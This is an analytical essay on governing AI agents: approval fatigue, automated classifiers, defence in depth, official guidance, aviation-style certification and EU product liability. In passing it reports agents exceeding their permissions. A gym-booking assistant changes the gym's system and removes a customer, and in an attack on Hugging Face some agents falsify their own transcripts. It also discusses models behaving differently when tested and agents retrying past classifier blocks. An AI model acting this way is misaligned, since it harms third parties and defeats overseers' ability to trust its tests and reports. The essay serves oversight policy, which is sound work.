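Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. In a test with dangerous commands, however, human testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. An automated classifier, a model that decides whether each action may go ahead, caught 937 of them, or 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

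Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used the results to justify making automated review the default on most of its plans, so independent replication would help. But surveys also suggest that attention fades. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own diligence, so practitioners may be less careful than they reported.

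Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they might otherwise have confused with the effect of awareness, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

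Writing rules in advance may not remove the need for users to pay attention while an agent works. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and the rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond the user's request than either alternative did. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make decisions during the day, and they then approved most of the actions they should have stopped.

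Approval seems to work better for a few substantial decisions. Hyrax also cites Anthropic data showing that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. The invoice company would therefore do better to ask a manager about each new supplier than about each payment.

### The arithmetic of layers

Because any limit can fail, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several overlapping ones, a strategy called defence in depth. Suppose three checks examine every payment and each misses 1% of the bad ones. If the checks are independent, meaning a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the chance that a bad payment gets past all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

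Now suppose that a shared fault disables all three checks in one run in 1,000, perhaps because they all rely on the same corrupted supplier record. The chance of a miss becomes 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001), or just over one in 1,000, which is about a thousand times worse. Improving the individual checks would barely help, because almost all the misses would come from the shared fault. Even if each check missed only 0.1% of bad payments, the total would still be about one in 1,000.

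Human reviewers can also miss much more than the example assumes. If one of the three checks is a person who misses 86.4% of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, about one bad payment in 11,600 gets through even if the checks are fully independent. Putting the same person behind a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous actions would only lower that share to about 9.5%.

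Small risks also accumulate over many runs. Let *p* be the chance that a run ends in a harmful action that no check stops. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one such action in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that runs ten times a day reaches 1,000 runs in 100 days. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one such action in those 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If *p* is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1%.

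Failures may also cluster, for instance when a wrong setting affects every run for a week. For the same average failure rate, clustering makes a company less likely to have any failures, but a company that has one is likely to have several. A daily spending cap is most useful in such a week because it limits the combined loss.

### Why an agent's search makes independence a poor assumption

Assuming that failures are independent is less reasonable for an agent than for two pumps that wear out separately, because a refusal can change what the agent does next. When a classifier blocks an action by Cursor's coding agent, Cursor sends the agent an explanation. The agent can then narrow the action, choose another tool or avoid the risky step. This is usually what the user wants, since the agent may find a safer way to do the job. But the same check may then have to screen a series of attempts.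 If a check misses 1% of harmful attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, even if the attempts are independent.

Searching also makes the layers less independent. Harmful actions that pass one check tend to look acceptable, so they will often pass the next one too, especially if both use similar models or rules. The checks could also share a gap if the deployer adjusted them all using test runs, because agents may behave differently in tests.

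An agent can cause these problems without having hostile aims. In the agencies' example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible switches off security updates because they require restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a real case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes changed the gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

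Deployers can reduce the problem by relying more on limits that don't have to judge whether an action looks acceptable. A spending cap that the bank enforces is as strong on the fiftieth attempt as on the first. Deployers can also treat refusals as warnings. The agencies advise prioritizing review of serious cases in which a control was triggered or a person refused an action. Cutting the agent off after several refusals would end the search. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise a user who refuses one command may leave the agent free to pursue the same result with another.

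### What official guidance asks of deployers

The American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), released the joint guidance on 1 May with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is aimed mainly at government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Besides the measures already described, the agencies ask organisations to:

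- start with low-risk tasks, expand an agent's access in stages, and reduce it again after failures
- make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person
- require human approval for actions with a high impact, such as deleting critical records
- state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk
- prepare and test plans for containing a compromised agent and recovering from the damage

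Much of this supports the case for ordinary governance. The agencies regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, and want organisations to manage their security within existing frameworks rather than treat it as a separate discipline. Their main principles, including least privilege and defence in depth, are familiar from older software.

But the agencies are less confident about how much these controls can do. They say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and standards mature. Yet they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also warn that controls designed for people don't always work for agents, and that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation nearly impossible. The guidance therefore supports using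 familiar controls for low-risk tasks, but not the claim that those controls already make agents safe for sensitive work.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to start with lower-risk uses, restrict permissions, keep human approval for sensitive actions and monitor agents continuously. Both documents are advisory, so their effect depends on whether deployers follow them.

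### How widely deployers use these limits

Some of the most detailed figures come from Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026. The most common measure, used by 63%, was to require approval or warnings before risky actions, which relies on attention that fades over a session. Another 53% restricted agents' access, and 50% required extra human review for high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so few had the records they would need to reconstruct an accident.

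The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so it cannot show what all developers do or what happens in a finance department. Its comparisons between developers are still worrying. Those who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards, and they tended to approve actions without close review more often. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving actions this way more often than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

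Usage data from Anthropic look more reassuring. The website jc-aiwiki, which summarises the company's study of agents built on its models, reports that 80% of tool calls had safeguards, 73% had a human in the loop and only 0.8% were irreversible. But 0.8% of a million calls is still 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could only examine calls individually and could not see how they combined into longer sequences. This matters for an agent like the one that pays invoices, because ten wrong payments of 500 euros may each look unremarkable.

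The technology for limiting agents is more widely available than these habits might suggest. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use, and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The paper also found that this readiness depends on a cooperative deployer and a user of low or medium capability, and that none of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that deployed the system itself. Controls on the platform around a model can survive retraining that removes limits built into the model itself.

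It is reasonable to assume that a company deploying an agent will cooperate when it wants to protect its own money. That assumption is weaker when a limit takes up the deployer's time and mainly protects other people, such as the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

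## Aviation-style governance: certification, incident reporting and independent investigation

Airlines also face limits that cost them money and mainly protect other people, but they cannot choose whether to follow them. Aviation authorities check the aircraft, the airline and the crew, and can ground any of them. Passenger flying has become extremely safe under this system, so writers on AI governance often take it as a model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting keep information reliable in aviation and clinical trials where private incentives would not. The study simulates the market for AI testing and does not examine that claim, so the comparison needs checking step by step.

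### From a new design to a grounded fleet

Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner for passenger service, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must review analyses, ground tests and test flights and issue a type certificate for the design. Prototypes need permission to fly and carry no paying passengers. An airline then needs an operator's certificate, and to get one it must show that it can maintain the aircraft and train its staff. Its pilots need licences and training on that type. The approved flight manual sets operating limits, such as a maximum weight, which the airline cannot waive.

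Under European rules, a mechanic who finds a crack in an aircraft's tail bracket normally has 72 hours to report it, even though the crack has hurt nobody. If an aircraft of that type crashes, a body separate from the regulator investigates. In the US, this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Under international rules, the investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can impose them through an airworthiness directive, which requires every owner of that type to replace the bracket by a set date. In an emergency, the FAA can ground the whole fleet.

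AI agents have a possible counterpart for each step, though few of these counterparts were law in early December 2026.

| Step in aviation | Counterpart for AI agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | An outside body examines a model or agent before release | Proposed in California. EU law makes developers test their most capable models but requires no prior approval |
| Operator's certificate and crew licences | Deployers prove that they and their supervisors can run agents safely | Missing as a general requirement |
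| Operating limits | Permissions that a deployer may not loosen | Mostly voluntary guidance |
| Occurrence reporting | Developers report serious failures and near misses | Law in the EU and some US states, for a narrow range of events |
| No-blame investigation | An independent body reconstructs what happened | Missing. California officials propose state inquiries after emergency shutdowns |
| Airworthiness directive or grounding | A regulator orders a correction or withdrawal | The European Commission can demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Proposed in California |

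A fault could be easier to correct in every copy of an agent than in a fleet of aircraft. If an agent runs on its developer's servers, one update reaches every user overnight, while an airline has to take each aircraft out of service. But nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, because the copies run on their machines.

AI governance has no real counterpart to aviation's permit for prototypes. OpenAI had lowered some safeguards for the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. European law requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, but neither the EU nor California requires developers to get permission before running a dangerous test.

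### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its runs. The chance that it gets through *n* independent test runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on *p* by asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A thousand runs without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, a rate at which an agent would fail three times, on average, in its next thousand runs.

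Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would need roughly 342,000 years to log those hours, and a fleet of a thousand would need 342 years.

Three billion hours of testing is less impractical for agents because developers can copy software. A million copies could run for that long in total in about four months. But copies doing similar tasks would not provide three billion hours of independent evidence, and somebody would have to recognise any harmful action among the harmless ones. The developer also could not substantially update the model during the test without restarting the count.

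### How aviation gets round the arithmetic

Engineers avoid the impossible test by assessing the aircraft part by part. Suppose a pump fails once in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 pumps on test rigs can accumulate in four months. If the aircraft has two of these pumps and needs only one, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 0.00001 × 0.00001, or one in ten billion. This figure holds only if the failures are independent, so engineers analyse whether a fire, a power loss or a maintenance mistake could disable both pumps at once.

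Duplication helps much less with software because two copies of a program can contain the same mistake. Certification relies instead on a specification, a written account of everything the program should do. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how this works under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. For software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, developers must trace every system requirement through more detailed requirements to the source code and the tests. They must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts against them even if it works correctly, and their evidence must pass review by someone who did not produce it.

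This method fails for a language model because the model's behaviour comes from training, not from code that engineers wrote to meet a requirement. Zietsman quotes a study for the EU's aviation safety agency that found the link between requirements and implementation to be "statistical rather than deterministic". A model may also give different answers to the same request.

A general-purpose agent is also hard to specify because its user decides what it should do only when the work begins. A developer can require a booking agent to stay under 600 euros, but a complete specification would also have to rule out holding a dozen seats under invented names and every other misuse of a web browser. Aviation bodies are drafting a standard for AI, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. According to Zietsman, it focuses more on defining the conditions in which a system may operate and setting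 statistical limits on its performance. This approach is better suited to a camera that recognises runways than to an agent that takes any request.

Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the written instructions that govern an agent, since these are fixed documents that an inspector can check for gaps. In his companion study, 37% of such documents fell below his quality threshold. He is promoting his own framework, and complete instructions are little use if the agent doesn't follow them. But clear instructions would at least let investigators compare what an agent did with what it was told to do.

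Certifying the limits around an agent looks more promising. The bank's cap on the invoice agent is ordinary software with one short requirement, that the agent never pay out more than 5,000 euros a day. Engineers can trace that requirement to code and test it. The aviation method can therefore work for an agent with a few well-defined tools. It is much less useful when an agent can write and run its own programs on an open network, because no short requirement covers the harm it could do.

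Approval also has to account for later changes. Under a related aviation standard for software tools, a tool's approval lapses if its working environment changes, unless the applicant shows the new environment is equivalent. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI define in advance which changes they may make and what performance would require a new submission. Either rule could apply to agents, although the aviation rule would be expensive for a deployer who adds a tool every week.

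### When an agent behaves differently in tests

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real ones, which is doubtful now that models more often recognise a test. Suppose an agent recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. If its real failure rate is *p*, its failure rate in testing is *p* × (1 − *r*), so a clean record only shows that *p* is below about 3/(*n* × (1 − *r*)). With 1,000 clean runs and an agent that recognises 90% of tests, the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the agent recognises every test, the clean record shows nothing about real use. Testers rarely know *r*, so they cannot simply correct for it.

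Regulators have faced this problem before, when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road, and European rules now include road tests. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the car. An agent might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and no line of code would reveal it.

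Checking how agents behave in service is still the right response. Airlines routinely analyse data from uneventful flights, and an inspector could similarly review a random sample of an agent's real work. This helps with failures that are fairly common and leave a reliable trace. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents falsified their own transcripts, so inspectors would need records that agents cannot alter. Sampling also offers little protection against a rare failure that does enormous harm the first time.

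### Keeping reports apart from blame

Aviation learns a great deal from errors that people report voluntarily. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and corrects the mistake in time may be the only person who noticed it. American pilots can report such errors to a confidential scheme run by NASA, which removes their names. If the error was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty. A separate rule protects accident investigations by barring American courts from admitting the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages. Victims can still sue the airline, but they have to prove their case by other means.

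A developer that expects its incident reports to be used in court has a reason to report as little as possible. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* therefore suggests a safe harbour like aviation's, which would protect developers from sanctions for what they report. Under a softer version, the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and would concentrate on monitoring them. Under the current rules, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

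A full safe harbour would be riskier for AI than for aviation. The people who use NASA's scheme are often pilots or mechanics reporting their own mistakes, while AI incident reports usually come from the company that chose the controls. If reporting removed the company's liability, the company could skip a precaution and then protect itself by reporting the resulting incident. Protecting only the report and the investigation would avoid this, because regulators and victims could still act on evidence they obtained elsewhere. The closest counterpart to a mechanic who reports a mistake is a whistleblower at an AI company.

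Investigators need to be independent of the regulator as well as the company, because the regulator's own approval may be part of the cause. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic system that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Inquiries criticised both Boeing and the FAA, which had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the pilots' procedures, which did not prevent the second. The authorities then grounded the fleet until Boeing had redesigned the system. Aviation's safeguards failed badly, but inquiries separate from the FAA could still expose its part in the failure.

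AI has no independent investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, but it also enforces the AI Act and can fine the companies it examines. LawAI recommends that California let its Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years, which would partly serve the purpose of a flight recorder. These powers would greatly improve on voluntary disclosure, but the office would also receive incident reports and run emergency responses, so it would be less independent than the NTSB.

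### What the law requires after an incident

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
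- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI argues that the only part of the definition that could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face is harm to property, and the Act seems to use "property" to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed fill the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Commission gives weight to both documents, but they do not bind companies or courts.

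OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the omission.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models, because it mainly applies to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A second model, which OpenAI released in July, was also involved, and LawAI considers that a more natural reason for the duty to apply. The regulator might never learn of an attack by internal models alone.

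*Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) states that no US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" since the start of 2026, but LawAI points out that three of its four categories require physical harm to have already happened. Theft of a model or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the category for catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped its sandbox and attacked another company would often fall outside all four.

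A qualifying report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. The state cannot use SB 53 to order a technical investigation, and it cannot pass the report to other developers exposed to the same failure. This is like an airline reporting a cracked bracket to an aviation authority that cannot warn other airlines.

SB 53 also applies only to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI says public data don't show whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack reached that level. Ansari points out that such thresholds have a broader weakness, because a system can gain ability after training by attempting a problem repeatedly. An ability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers once might need only 10^24 when it can try many times.

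Illinois and New York have laws similar to California's, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) classifies the three states' laws, including Illinois's SB 315, as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

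LawAI's main remedy is to require developers to report certain events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, whether or not they cause harm. Developers would also report near misses, and the duty would cover all their general-purpose models, including those still in training. This is much closer to how aviation treats the cracked bracket. Observable events are also harder to dispute than a developer's own estimate of catastrophic risk.

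### The audit rules of 2026

California has gone furthest towards outside examination. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. An executive order then required officials to put both laws into effect sooner. The laws help establish AI auditing as a recognised profession, but a registry does not by itself require developers to hire an auditor.

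A California state report in November recommended that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also recommended cutting the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

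The state could also order an emergency shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect immediately, the developer could challenge it in court, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance. This proposal comes closest to aviation's sequence of grounding, inquiry and correction, but the inquiry would follow a shutdown order, not every serious incident.

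None of this was law in early December. Saxena reported in late November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted bills and wanted legislators to pass them within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators could introduce the bills from 7 December.

Auditors' independence depends partly on who chooses them. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies to keep getting work. The November report suggests that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, and that the state should license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. The FAA's experience with Boeing makes these measures look essential.

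The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models, make an internal team responsible for checking the controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

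At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also aim for a board committee to review compliance by then. Unlike an airliner that fails certification, which cannot legally carry passengers, a model that fails an audit under the accord can stay on sale unless its developer withdraws it.

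## Product-style governance: intended use, maker's duties and liability

Unlike the White House accord, product law can force a product off the market. Most goods do not need an authority's approval before sale, because many of the maker's duties continue after the sale.

The maker of an electric heater states an intended use, such as warming a dry indoor room, and tests the design for that use and for foreseeable misuse, such as leaving a towel on top. It writes instructions and declares that the heater meets the safety rules. After the sale, it has to follow up on complaints and accidents. If heaters start catching fire, the maker recalls them, or an authority orders it to. Anyone burned because of a defect can claim compensation without showing that the maker was careless.

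Product recalls often work badly because the maker of a heater, for example, seldom knows who bought it, and some owners never see the notice. A company that hosts an agent avoids both problems, because it knows every account and can update or stop the agent itself. Defenders of ordinary governance can therefore argue that product law should work better for agents than for heaters, at least when the maker hosts them. Unlike a heater, a hosted agent stays under its maker's control after it is sold, so it is reasonable for the maker's duties to last as long as the service.

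### One agent under the AI Act

AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, guidance from an industry foundation for agent technology, gives an example of how an agent's legal classification can change when its job changes. In the example, a software company sells an office assistant built on a model it rents from a large AI developer. An employer uses the assistant to summarise documents. Later, a manager connects it to the firm's hiring records and asks it to rank job applicants.

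The AI Act has separate rules for the model and for the system around it, and an agent usually involves both. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a model counts as general-purpose if it can do many different tasks, even if it is not among the most advanced. Heavier duties apply to models that pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk, and must assess and reduce the risks. The code of practice requires it to examine four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 developers that have signed the code, with Meta the most prominent to refuse. They also note that signatories must test how a model behaves with tools, as part of a larger system. But a developer cannot test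 a connection that nobody has thought of yet, such as one that gives the model access to hiring records.

Under the EU AI Act, a software company's duties depend on the system's intended use. A system meant to summarise documents brings few duties. One meant to rank job applicants falls under employment, one of eight areas in which the Act classes AI systems as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate and robust. Accuracy is a difficult standard to apply to many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single decision is clearly correct.

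Either the software company or the employer could owe these duties, depending on how the company described its product. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the company properly excluded hiring, the employer becomes the legal provider by changing the assistant's purpose. The law can therefore identify someone responsible in both cases, but the manager who typed the request may not know that it made his firm the provider of a high-risk AI system.

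Providers mostly classify their own systems and check their own compliance. In a study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028. Until the employment rules apply, job applicants depend on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

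The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which is one basis for classifying an AI system as high-risk. An AI system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a system meant solely for convenience or automation doesn't qualify. This gives more weight to the provider's description of the system, which suits agents poorly because their users keep finding new uses for them.

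### Taking an agent off the market

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. The office assistant comes under a national market surveillance authority, although the AI Office still supervises the model inside it.

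In some circumstances, authorities can ask other companies to block the connection customers use to reach an AI system. Withdrawing a model would disable every product built on it, including the safe ones, so the Commission may hesitate to do it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act expressly requires authorities to respond, for example with a recall, when a high-risk system causes a serious incident, but leaves the response to the Commission's discretion when the incident involves a model.

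Someone also has to recognise when an agent is dangerous enough to withdraw. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work, including research and industrial policy. METR had 30, and almost all of its risk evaluations concerned agents. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. They found no clear plan for how the office would get the computing power to test advanced models.

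### The same agent under the Product Liability Directive

People harmed by an agent cannot sue under the AI Act, but they can use the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a law from 1985. The Directive treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or reaches it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so bad advice from a chatbot may fall outside the Directive, but an agent fits more easily because running it can cause damage.

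The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), as corrected, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched on 9 December under neither the old law nor the new one. An agent already on sale before the new law applies stays under the old one, where the status of software is uncertain, but a substantial modification makes it a new product. An update can be substantial if it changes what the agent does in a way the maker did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates a new danger or increases the risk. For example, giving an agent sold in 2026 the ability to make payments in 2027 could be a substantial modification.

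According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect is likely, and does not have to explain how an AI system works internally. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Postponing the high-risk rules makes claims harder in the meantime, because a claimant cannot cite a breach of rules that do not yet apply.

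The maker's continuing control matters most when a defect appears after launch. Under the EU Directive, a maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. The Directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a maker that could have fixed a dangerous agent and didn't may have to pay for the harm.

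Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn or gain new features after sale. In the preamble, the European Union adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the resulting harm. This answers part of the objection that nobody can be responsible for a step nobody foresaw. It is less clear how the passage applies to an agent whose model stays the same between updates, because such an agent may surprise its maker without having learned anything after sale.

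The software company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim. If a defect in the rented model made the assistant defective, the victim could also claim from the model's developer. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability if the attack exploited a defect.

These rules cover only a narrow range of harm and leave out many typical agent failures. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use for work.

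| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes |
| Turns off the heating in an old man's house, and he falls ill | Yes |
| Books a consultant's flight to the wrong city | No, because she has lost only money |
| Pays a company's money to a fraudster | No, because the victim is a company |
| Ranks job applicants by sex | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
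| Corrupts the records on a company's servers | No, because the data are for professional use |

Victims in the last four cases may have claims under contract, discrimination or negligence law. The Directive's presumptions may not apply to those claims, and victims may have to prove that somebody was at fault.

### Rules that follow the artefact

Gardhouse and colleagues call the AI Act's approach artefact-centric, meaning it ties duties to a particular model or system. But an agent's dangers also depend on its tools, its permissions and where it acts. The office assistant became riskier when the manager connected it to the hiring records, though its model had not changed. A new tool can raise the danger without changing the stated purpose or the computing power used in training, so it may trigger no extra duties. The Act also has few rules for companies that supply tools to agents, unless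 they provide a model or an AI system. Instead, it relies mostly on contracts between these companies and the makers of high-risk systems.

California and New York place their main duties on large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues think this avoids some classification problems but may miss capable agents from smaller companies.

This criticism applies less to the Product Liability Directive, because courts judge a product partly by the other products that people will foreseeably connect to it. But a manufacturer does not become responsible for an outside tool merely by allowing it to be connected. If the employer added a faulty tool on its own initiative, the software company might be liable only if a safe assistant should have handled the fault.

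Gardhouse and colleagues propose drawing on contract law, tort law and financial regulation to regulate the environments in which agents act, including their tools, permissions and interfaces. A financial regulator might, for example, require banks to cap any payment that software starts without a person's approval. Such a rule would cover the invoice agent regardless of which model it used or how its maker described it. It resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of putting defences against phishing in email systems and browsers.

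Environmental rules are for now a direction for research, and Gardhouse and colleagues leave the details to later work. Banks already have regulators who could write such rules. Many websites and software registries have no comparable regulator, and an agent with a browser can visit hundreds of them in a day. The rules would also make banks and website owners pay for precautions against risks that AI companies created.

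### Regulating the user interface

Feng and colleagues would regulate the screen through which people use an agent. Several jurisdictions already require marketing emails to include a way to unsubscribe with one click. A sender can honour that button only by keeping a list of people who have left, so a rule about the screen changes the system behind it. The researchers examined 22 agentic systems and identified six design patterns that regulators could require:

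- **Visible reasoning, plans and actions.** Users can follow what the agent does, although its stated reasons may not match what actually produced an action.
- **Transfer of control.** Users can interrupt the agent or take over the task.
- **Watch mode.** On sensitive sites such as a bank's, the agent records less and works only under the user's direct supervision. The user may still be looking without paying attention.
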